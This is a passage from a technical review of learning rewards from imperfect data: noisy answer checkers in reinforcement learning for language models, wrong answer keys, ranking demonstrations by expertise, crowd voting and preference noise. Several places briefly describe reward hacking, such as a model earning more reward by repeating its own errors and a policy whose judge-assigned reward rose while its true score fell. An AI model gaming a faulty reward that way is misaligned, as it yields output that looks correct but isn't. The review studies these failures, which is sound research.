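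Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) fits a curve instead of using a ranking. An older method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), first produces a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to that policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits a sigmoid to the scores as a function of noise level. It then trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches the sigmoid's prediction for its noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise while the rough reward is still training, so that the reward function is trained on bad runs before it scores them.

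The paper gives two sets of correlations between D-REX's learned reward and the true reward. The introduction lists 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621 for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, while the results table lists 0.845, −0.023 and 0.621 for D-REX on runs from its own clones. The 0.797 is the figure for D-REX on runs from AIRL, and 0.854 looks like a misprint of 0.845. The table below uses the figures from the results table.

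| Robot | D-REX, cloned runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The two methods did about equally well on the cloned runs, and both failed completely in Hopper. Both worked there when given Noisy-AIRL runs instead, so the source of the runs mattered far more than the spacing. SSRR's curve made a large difference only for Ant. Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a run when Hopper or Ant falls, which removed the shortcut of rewarding survival and may have made D-REX's task harder than in the original experiments.

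Policies trained on the SSRR rewards earned returns of 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944 on the three robots, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. For each method, Chen and colleagues picked the one of five reward functions that correlated best with the true reward, which would be impossible on a task without a known reward. They also taught a real robot arm a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster on average than the human demonstrations. That average covers ten successful strokes and excludes the misses, which were about a quarter of the robot's attempts.

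### Answer checks for language models

Success checks are now a standard way to train language models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are trained with this method (Gupta and Joshi, 2026).

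The check sorts answers into two ranks, pass and fail. GRPO, the usual training algorithm, computes each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

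The person who wrote the answer key or the tests chose what to measure, and that usually leaves out the reasoning. A model can make two mistakes that cancel out and still earn full reward. *Cliff* (2026) describes a training method in which a second model, the teacher, also judges the steps of a mathematical solution. The teacher and the answer check agreed on 85% to 90% of solutions, but the teacher rejected a noticeable number that passed the check. Some of these rejections may be the teacher's errors, since agreement was lower with a weaker teacher.

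Checks also make mistakes about the answer itself. A false negative rejects a correct answer, as when a program that compares text fails to match "0.5" with "1/2". A false positive accepts a wrong one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the direction depends on what the program compares and who built it:

- Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they miss 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions they miss 42% to 65%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.
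- Tests for code tend to err the other way, because a few tests can't cover every case. When researchers expanded the tests in a popular benchmark 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29%.
- Language models acting as checkers often accept too much. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate) summarizes both kinds of error in one number. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J is the difference, 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses these two rates to look for a threshold beyond which learning collapses. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the result, the model learns more slowly as J shrinks, stops learning when J is zero, and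 gets worse when J is negative. The analysis treats errors as random, so it doesn't cover a checker that fails in the same way every time.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors that do repeat. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of the accuracy reached with a correct key. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. After a fuller review with GPT-5 models and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong.

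They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024, with several kinds of faulty reward:

- **Model errors as the key.** The key for each problem was a wrong answer that the same model had produced earlier. Accuracy ended 8.5 to 10 percentage points below training on a correct key, depending on the benchmark.
- **Random numbers as the key.** Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.
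- **A check on format only.** Any answer in the requested box earned the reward. The result was similar to, or slightly better than, training on the model's own errors.

The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When half the keys were wrong, five newer training algorithms, including one designed to correct for faulty rewards, still ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind.

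An answer key made from a model's own mistakes is especially harmful because the model already tends to give those answers. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones by repeating those mistakes. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

Real answer keys contain many errors too. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on both the original and the corrected versions. Models trained on the original were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. This is the most realistic of their tests, because people had made the errors while writing the key.

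### When a faulty check does little harm

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the program had a fixed chance of reversing all the test results for the whole group of answers. With no reversals, the model scored 0.890 on new problems, where 1 means passing every test. The average stayed within one percentage point of that at reversal rates up to 20%, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped sharply from 40% onwards.

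Those averages are uncertain because they come from only 90 test problems. At the 20% rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The errors also did less harm because they reversed whole groups of answers. Reversing a group flips the sign of every weight in it, so with a 20% chance of reversal, the average push is 60% as strong as normal and still points the right way. Errors in individual answers scramble the order within the group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual answers or individual test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854, respectively, though they ran each version only twice.

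They also replaced the tests with language models that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the reward from that judge kept rising. These were single runs, but they suggest that "good enough" depends heavily on the checker.

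The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model saw a problem, so results reversed on one visit were usually correct on the next. A wrong key is wrong on every visit, and Zhu and Kang's keys rewarded mistakes the model was already making. Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are a poor model of real checkers, which generally give the same verdict on the same answer. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled tests don't cover persistent blind spots. The results are also compatible at low error rates, since 10% wrong keys lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by only 1.5 points.

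A developer therefore learns more from a list of the answers a checker gets wrong than from its error rate, but training doesn't supply that list. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the data available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. A correct solution and a wrong one that passes are both recorded as a 1. They propose auditing some of the answers by other means and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, this partial audit was enough to reduce the accepted errors and increase the share of correct responses.

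## Ranking by the demonstrator's expertise

A developer can rank demonstrations by the expertise of the people who made them. Every recording by an expert goes above every recording by a novice, so nobody has to watch them. The developer can judge expertise by job title, years of practice or past results, so the method also works for tasks that have no score. It assumes that the expert's attempts are better than the novice's.

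In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, Castro, Li and Zhang (2019, written in 2011) used GPS records to rank 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China, by the share of the day each spent without a passenger. They took ten drivers from each of three ranks and computed how often each driver used each road. Their program searched for a reward for each road that put the better drivers' total rewards as far as possible above the worse drivers'. The result gave high values to areas around bus stations and hospitals, and low values to mountain roads. They judged the result by whether it looked plausible and did not test it by having drivers follow it.

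They included the worse drivers because expert driving alone reveals too little about the alternatives. For example, an expert who always takes the best of three roads never shows whether the other two are slightly worse or disastrous. Brown and colleagues later adapted this argument in D-REX, where they ranked recordings instead of people.

### Why the errors come in blocks

Suppose an experienced operator joins the novice who carried the cup and also makes four attempts. In one of the operator's attempts, the cup spills four times before it falls.

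| Operator | Returns of the four recordings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5, 4, 2, −4 | 1.75 |
| Novice | 3, 1, −2, −3 | −0.25 |

The expert is better on average, so the ranking of the two people is correct. Applying the same ranking to their recordings produces 16 pairs, each with the expert's run on top, and five of them are wrong. The run in which the expert dropped the cup ranks above all four of the novice's runs, and the expert's run with three spills ranks above the novice's best run, which had two. Ranking accuracy is therefore 11 out of 16, or 69%. The rule leaves the other 12 possible pairs tied because each compares two runs by the same person.

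Four of the five errors involve the recording of the dropped cup. If the novice had made 50 attempts, all better than that one, the recording would have produced 50 wrong pairs. Correct labels on the same recording could outweigh random errors, but here every label on it is wrong.

A reward function can also fit the labels by scoring a demonstrator's habits rather than how well the task was done. If the expert always holds the gripper low and the novice never does, a function that gives higher reward for a low gripper fits all 16 labels, including the wrong ones. Recordings from more people would help, unless the experts all share the same habit.

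Castro and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing each driver's average over a month, so a bad shift counted for little. They still had trouble learning good routes through the city, rather than good places to find passengers. They often found drivers in the wrong rank, and removing the ones who fitted the order worst greatly improved the results. However, this can also remove a driver who fits badly because he is right and the others are wrong.

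### How well standing predicts quality

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) let anyone passing by in a university café use a two-armed robot to pick up candy. Over two weeks, they collected 817 sessions from 231 people and scored every moment by hand, from 0 for playing around to 3 for smooth work with few retries.

Each person began with a tutorial that took less than a minute. People who completed it smoothly tended to do better afterwards, but the relationship was loose. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using the tutorial only as a rough first filter. After each session, users also rated whether the controls felt intuitive, whether the session was fun and whether the robot had done what they wanted. Users who gave low ratings did worse on average, but the performance of those who gave high ratings ranged from poor to good. Because the questions were about the experience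 rather than the user's own skill, they test self-assessment only indirectly.

Quality also varied within a single session. One user filled a cup with jelly beans fairly well, then started adding other candy. Mirchandani and colleagues gave the first part a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0. A single rank for the person, or even for the whole recording, would not reflect that change.

A more direct test comes from robomimic, a collection of robot recordings and training programs. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"), and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In one task the robot moves a can into a bin, and in a harder one it fits a square nut over a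 rod.

The table gives the success rates of policies trained on each group's recordings. BC is plain behavior cloning, and BC-RNN is a version whose network also uses observations from the recent past.

| Training recordings | Can, BC | Can, BC-RNN | Square, BC | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
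| Worse and better (200) | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better (200) | 90.7% | 100.0% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

The three groups are in the expected order in every column, so experience predicted how useful a person's recordings were. On the harder task, the better operators' recordings gave a much higher success rate than those of the other two groups.

A developer may still have reason to keep the worse recordings. Adding them to the better ones lowered plain BC's success on the square task from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised BC-RNN's from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the okay recordings instead helped BC-RNN about as much. Quality still mattered, since 200 recordings by a single skilled operator gave 84.0%. RoboCrowd's results were also mixed. Training on the café and expert recordings together gave lower performance than training on the expert recordings alone on four of six tasks. When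 Mirchandani and colleagues followed the joint training with training on only the expert recordings, performance was higher than with expert data alone on four of the six.

Mandlekar and colleagues also report the recordings' lengths, which they treat as a rough sign of quality. On the square task, the better operators averaged 185 time steps (standard deviation 46), the okay ones 265 (78) and the worse ones 357 (150). If the lengths followed normal distributions, a random recording by a better operator would be shorter than one by a worse operator about 86% of the time. A recording by an okay operator would be shorter than one by a worse operator only about 71% of the time. Speed is an imperfect measure of quality, as the slow cup deliveries showed, but the overlap in lengths suggests how many pairs a ranking of people might get wrong.

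In one of their data sets, an experienced operator recorded the can task twice from each of 100 starting positions, once correctly and once deliberately throwing the can out of reach. Ranking by person would put all 200 recordings at the top. BC-RNN trained on all of them succeeded 70% of the time, although 100 good recordings of this task are enough for near-perfect results.

### Estimating skill from the recordings

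A developer who knows who made each recording, but not how good each person is, can try to estimate skill from the data. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method that learns a policy and each person's skill at the same time.

ILEED describes each state by a list of numbers, f(s), for the abilities that the state calls for, and each person i by a matching list, w(i), for the abilities that the person has. Multiplying the lists entry by entry, adding up the results and squeezing the total into the range from 0 to 1 gives the person's skill in that state:

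skill = σ(f(s) · w(i))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A person can therefore be good at gripping and bad at steering. If there are n possible actions, the chance that person i takes action a in state s is

P(a) = skill × π(a) + (1 − skill) / n

where π is the ideal policy that ILEED is trying to learn. Someone with a skill of 1 follows that policy exactly, and someone with a skill of 0 acts at random. Training adjusts the policy and the skills together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

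Suppose there are four actions and the ideal one is to move forward. Under ILEED's model, a person with a skill of 0.9 moves forward 92.5% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 does so 40% of the time. A left turn has a probability of 2.5% for the skilled person, which gives a loss of 3.7, and 20% for the unskilled person, which gives a loss of 1.6. Training therefore pushes the policy less strongly to imitate the unskilled person's oddities. If every skill is set to 1, ILEED becomes ordinary behavior cloning.

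Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7%. On robomimic's square task, ILEED averaged 66.4% over seven combinations of the operator groups, against 61.6% for BC-RNN. Its advantage was about 7 to 8 percentage points when trained on a single group, 3 to 4 on two groups, and zero on all six people, where both methods scored 78.0%. This is odd, because a method that distinguishes good operators from bad ones should help most when the operators differ most. The larger training sets may have left less room for improvement.

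Chess ratings allow a more direct check on the skill estimates. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames by online players rated between about 1,000 and 2,000 and divided the players into five rating bands. ILEED, which was not given the ratings, estimated skills of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.933 and 0.933, from the lowest band to the highest. The order is right, but the estimates for the top two bands are almost indistinguishable.

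Only one experiment, with simulated demonstrators, supports modeling skill as varying by state. Each of the three demonstrators had mastered one of three small grid puzzles and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. In the other experiments, letting skill vary by state didn't improve the results, so Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single skill level.

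ILEED's main weakness is that it assumes mistakes are random. If five of six operators share a bad habit, the policy learns that habit and the sixth operator looks unskilled.

### Why good and bad can come out reversed

A newer method, LEOS-IL, allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every person's recording is a mixture of steps from one good policy and one bad policy, and that people differ only in the proportions. The method estimates those proportions as follows:

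1. It gives each person a random starting proportion of good steps, between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains a network to score how likely each step is to be good. Nobody has labeled the steps, so the network learns from the names instead: its scores, combined with the current proportions, must predict who recorded each step.
3. It resets each person's proportion to the share of their steps that scored above 0.5.
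4. It repeats the last two steps, and starts again if everyone ends up with nearly the same proportion.

This can separate the two kinds of step, but it can't tell which kind is good. Suppose 80% of Ann's steps and 30% of Ben's are good. If the program swaps the two labels, its estimates become 20% for Ann and 70% for Ben, which fit the recordings equally well. Treating the more common kind as good isn't a safe fix, because most of the demonstrators may be poor. ILEED avoids the ambiguity by assuming that bad behavior is random, which makes it recognizable.

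Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check the labels on five steps. If most are wrong, the program swaps all the labels. They found that one check worked about as well as five, since the expert only has to settle which of two groups is the good one. Five checks are safer when the labels are less reliable. In their hardest case, about 14% of the labels were wrong, so checking one random step would lead to the wrong decision about swapping 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority of five.

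The scores then serve as a reward function for reinforcement learning, and the program keeps adjusting them while training the new policy. Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with six artificial demonstrators. Each demonstrator's share of good steps was between 10% and 90% in one test and only 5% to 15% in the other. The table gives average rewards.

| Robot | ILEED, 10–90% good | LEOS-IL, 10–90% good | ILEED, 5–15% good | LEOS-IL, 5–15% good |
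|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,428 | 6,085 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,526 | 8,751 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 17 | 305 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker2D | 440 | 3,959 | 605 | 2,962 |

ILEED did about as well as plain behavior cloning here, which suggests that its assumption that mistakes are random matters. But the comparison favors LEOS-IL in several ways. LEOS-IL could practice in the simulator, while ILEED had only the recordings. Pan and colleagues built the demonstrators from one good and one bad policy, as their method assumes. They also set the share of steps that the program treats as good to the true average, which a developer with real recordings wouldn't know. They didn't test the method on human demonstrators, who make many different kinds of mistake.

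### Experts who write and grade text

For language models, expertise matters both in writing answers and in judging them. Some of the most detailed evidence is from medicine, and although much of it comes from tests of models rather than from training data, both involve the same kind of judgment.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, has physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion, such as one on referring emergencies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. Much of the agreement on the rest could be due to chance, because the physicians passed 77% of answers overall, and two graders passing answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

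Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but their test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

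Missing information mattered more. When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for clear questions. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving graders fuller cases might therefore increase agreement more than hiring more senior graders, although even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

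*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared grading by physicians of different seniority. For this Chinese medical benchmark, 141 licensed physicians wrote cases and 30 criteria for each. Two groups then graded the same model answers. One had 80 residents, who are still in training, and 10 attending physicians, while the other had 45 physicians, all attending or more senior. Agreement averaged 0.772 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grading would score about 0.5. Zheng and colleagues don't report agreement within each group, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from seniority.

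They also had physicians from top-tier hospitals write their own answers to 285 cases, and other physicians grade them. On average, the answers met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. Eleven language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark, according to an automated grader that was stricter than the physicians. A short answer can be sound and still miss many criteria, so these scores don't prove that the models gave better advice, but they are a reason to grade experts' answers before ranking them highest in a training set. *GDPval* (2025) compares industry experts' work with models' work in other fields, instead of assuming that the experts' work is better.

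The case for credentials is stronger when the expert is judging rather than demonstrating. Zheng and colleagues separated general criteria, such as clear communication and safety disclaimers, from criteria about the medical content of the case. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria but only 38.8% of the medical ones. A judge without medical training can assess the general criteria but may be unable to assess the medical ones, and so would tend to overrate the answers.

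In one case, a patient on a cancer immunotherapy appeared to have developed lung inflammation from the drug. All eleven models left out the same specialist tests and the same steps for managing the drug's side effects. A lay reader would notice these omissions only if they knew that such tests and steps existed. Combining the votes of more lay readers wouldn't help if none of them knew. Neither HealthBench nor *ClinConsensus* had lay people grade the same answers, so they don't measure how much better the physicians were at catching such errors.

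## Ranking by crowd judgment

Crowd ranking combines quick judgments from many people, usually paid strangers. Each person may be careless or know little about the task, but if they make different mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out. If most of the crowd makes the same mistake, adding more people only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Crowd rankings of Atari games

In 2019, Brown and colleagues repeated their Atari experiments with crowd rankings instead of game scores, keeping the same 12 recordings per game and training settings. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a brief description of the game's goal and watched two recordings side by side. They then chose the performance they thought was better or answered "Not Sure".

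Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one as the label. They dropped a pair if the top answers tied or "Not Sure" was the most common, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game. The table lists the games by ranking accuracy, measured against the game score. Each T-REX score is the average over 30 episodes for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Pairs kept | Ranking accuracy | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
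|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |
| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Q*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |

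T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games with crowd rankings and in seven with the true rankings. The paper's main text gives the crowd's accuracy as 63% to 88%, but that range omits Enduro, which had the lowest accuracy and the worst collapse.

Ranking accuracy alone does not predict how much ranking errors lower the policy's score. In Beam Rider the crowd got 34 pairs right and 20 wrong, and the policy scored slightly higher than with the true ranking. In Enduro the crowd also got 34 right but 24 wrong, and the policy scored almost nothing. The crowd got 11 pairs wrong in Pong and 11 in Seaquest. The Seaquest policy lost 12% of its score but still beat the best demonstration, while the Pong policy scored well below the best demonstration. Hero provides no evidence because T-REX failed there even with the true ranking.

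Some of these differences probably come from the games. Brown and colleagues had switched to whole recordings for Enduro because short clips failed there even with correct labels, so the game may have been unusually sensitive to wrong labels. In Pong, the reward function gave more reward to long games than to winning even when the ranking was correct, which left little room for ranking errors to make it worse.

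Misranking two very different recordings does more harm than misranking two similar ones. Brown and colleagues report only the total accuracy for each game, so their results can't show how much of the damage came from a few bad mistakes.

With only three training runs per ranking, the best run depends partly on luck, so the higher scores in Breakout, Q*bert and Beam Rider don't mean that the crowd's rankings were better than those based on game score. Luck matters especially in Q*bert, where the policy trained on the true ranking got its score from a repeatable trick.

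### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose six people judge a pair and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least four are right is

15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ = 0.74.

They split three against three on 19% of pairs, and the majority is right on 74% and wrong on 7%. If the developer drops the ties, the majority is right on 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.07), or about 91%, of the remaining pairs. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

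| Each voter is right | Majority right | Tie | Majority wrong | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 40% | 31% | 29% | 58% |
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% | 75% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 98% |

Voting therefore helps a lot when voters are moderately accurate, but very little when they are nearly random. If the voters were independent, Enduro's accuracy of 58.6% would imply that individual voters were right only about 53% of the time.

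Near-random voting doesn't seem to explain the errors, because there were too few ties. Six independent voters, each correct 53% of the time, would tie on about 20 of the 66 pairs, but Brown and colleagues dropped only eight tied pairs in Enduro. The workers agreed with each other more often than that, yet they were often wrong.

The combination of few ties and low accuracy suggests that on some pairs most workers preferred the worse recording. They may have favored steady driving, for example, while the game awards points for overtaking other cars. Differences in difficulty can't fully explain the combination, because if some pairs were obvious and the rest were toss-ups, the obvious pairs would reduce ties but also raise accuracy. The evidence is only suggestive, because "Not Sure" answers also change how often votes tie.

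Brown and colleagues expected the crowd's accuracy to be a worst case, since the workers had not played the games themselves and some might have clicked at random to get paid. More votes would reduce the effect of random clicking. But if 60% of all potential workers prefer the worse of two recordings, a majority vote of six workers would be wrong more often than right, and a majority vote of 600 would almost certainly be wrong.

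### Giving better workers more weight

A simple majority counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method estimates the right answers and each person's error rates together, so it doesn't need to know in advance which answers are right. For questions with two possible answers, a simplified version works as follows:

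1. Take the majority answer to every question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each worker's accuracy from how often the worker agrees with the current guesses.
3. Vote again, this time giving more weight to the workers with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a worker with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, and zero at 50%. One worker at 90% therefore outweighs five at 60%, whose weights add up to 2.03.

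Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), applies a similar idea to the Bradley-Terry model. Each worker has a reliability η, the chance that the worker's answer follows the model instead of reversing it. If the Bradley-Terry model gives item i a probability p of beating item j, the chance that the worker prefers i is

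ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p).

Recordings D and C of the cup deliveries have returns of 3 and 1, so p is 0.88. A worker with an η of 0.9 prefers D 80% of the time, and a worker with an η of 0.5 prefers D half the time whatever the recordings show. A worker with an η of 0.1 prefers D 20% of the time. This worker may have misread which button means "better", but their answers are still useful because the method can reverse them. Fitting the model gives a score for every item and a reliability for every worker.

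Both methods need each worker to judge enough items for the estimates to be meaningful. Both also score each worker by agreement with the other workers, so they can't remove a mistake that most workers share.

Suppose six workers each rank all four cup deliveries. Five prefer speed and order the recordings A, D, C, B from worst to best. The sixth wants to avoid spills and orders them A, B, C, D. The majority ranking matches that of the five, so each of them appears to be 100% accurate. The sixth agrees with the majority only on the three pairs that include A, the dropped cup, and so appears to be 50% accurate. The method gives this worker, the only one watching for spills, a weight of zero, the same as someone guessing at random.

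Fixing this requires information from outside the crowd. A developer can mix in pairs with known answers and use them to estimate each worker's accuracy, but someone the developer trusts must first decide the right answers.

### How much of human preference data is wrong

Most collections of human preferences have no equivalent of a game score to check against, so estimates of their error rates depend heavily on the method. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in five data sets used to train reward models for chatbots. They flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) as noisy in HH-RLHF, a collection of people's choices between chatbot answers that Anthropic published in 2022.

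The flags came from Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels contradicting a classifier's predictions. Nobody rechecked the flagged samples by hand, so the 39% measures disagreement between people and a classifier, either of which could be wrong.

| Data set | Source of labels | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.1% |
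| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The method probably exaggerates the noise in data sets made of comparisons. Pan and colleagues model each answer separately instead of in pairs, so they would count an answer as good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost, even though a winning answer isn't necessarily good.

Correctly comparing cup deliveries B, C and D gives three pairs and six labels. D is labeled good twice, B is labeled bad twice, and C is labeled good once (against B) and bad once (against D). A classifier that takes only C as input must mismatch one of C's two labels, even though every comparison is correct.

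This would fit the pattern in the table, since HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, while the three data sets with low estimates include ratings of individual answers. The 39% is therefore weak evidence about how many pairs in HH-RLHF are in the wrong order. Some training losses correct for a known error rate, and a developer who set that rate to 39% might correct far too much.

Robot tasks have a reward to compare people's choices with. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked people's choices between clips of a simulated robot hand turning a pen. The choices contradicted the task's reward in 60% of pairs in a data set of recordings from people, and in 55% of pairs in another that included recordings from a cloned policy.

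Random clicking would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a 60% rate unless the data set is very small. Yang and colleagues call the contradictions noise and conclude that they limit their method's performance. But people may have judged the clips by a different standard. Someone watching a short clip may prefer a secure grip and smooth movement, while the reward depends on how closely the pen matches a target position. The labels might be mostly right by that person's standard.

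Policies trained on these labels still scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two data sets. These policies learned from fixed recordings, and the method for the pen task included a form of behavior cloning, so some of the score may come from copying competent recordings, as in TROFI's 3D game. The scores therefore don't show on their own that the labels contained useful information about the task.

### Rating one clip at a time

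People can also rate clips individually, which lets them record that both clips in a pair are bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduces R4, a method that learns a reward function from such ratings. Each training step takes one clip from every rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares these ranks with the ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the average squared difference:

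((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 0.67.

Ordinary ranks jump when two clips swap places, so they give training no usable gradient. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation of ranking.

The researchers tested R4 with eight people, seven of whom worked in computing or AI. The two tasks were Reacher, in which a robot arm had to move its tip to a target and stay there, and Hopper, the one-legged robot. Participants could replay clips, skip any they were unsure about, and choose how many rating classes to use. They used 4 to 12 classes, and some participants put only one clip in a class.

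The participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, but R4 still trained better policies than an earlier method that also learns from ratings. In Hopper, R4's average return was 1,410, compared with 724 for the earlier method. In Reacher, where returns are negative and higher is better, the averages were −27.7 and −44.6. In Reacher, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with ratings calculated from the true reward.

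A short derivation in the paper helps explain this tolerance. Suppose the ratings of a clip vary around an average μ, and R is the rank that the reward function predicts for it. The expected loss is

(R − μ)² + the variance of the ratings.

The reward function can't change the variance, so training moves R towards μ. If a good clip is equally likely to get a 1, 2 or 3 and a worse one a 0, 1 or 2, the worse clip gets the higher rating one time in nine, but their averages of 2 and 1 are still in the right order. Each participant rated a clip once, so this averaging must happen across similar clips. It fails if a shared or systematic mistake gives a worse kind of clip a higher average rating.

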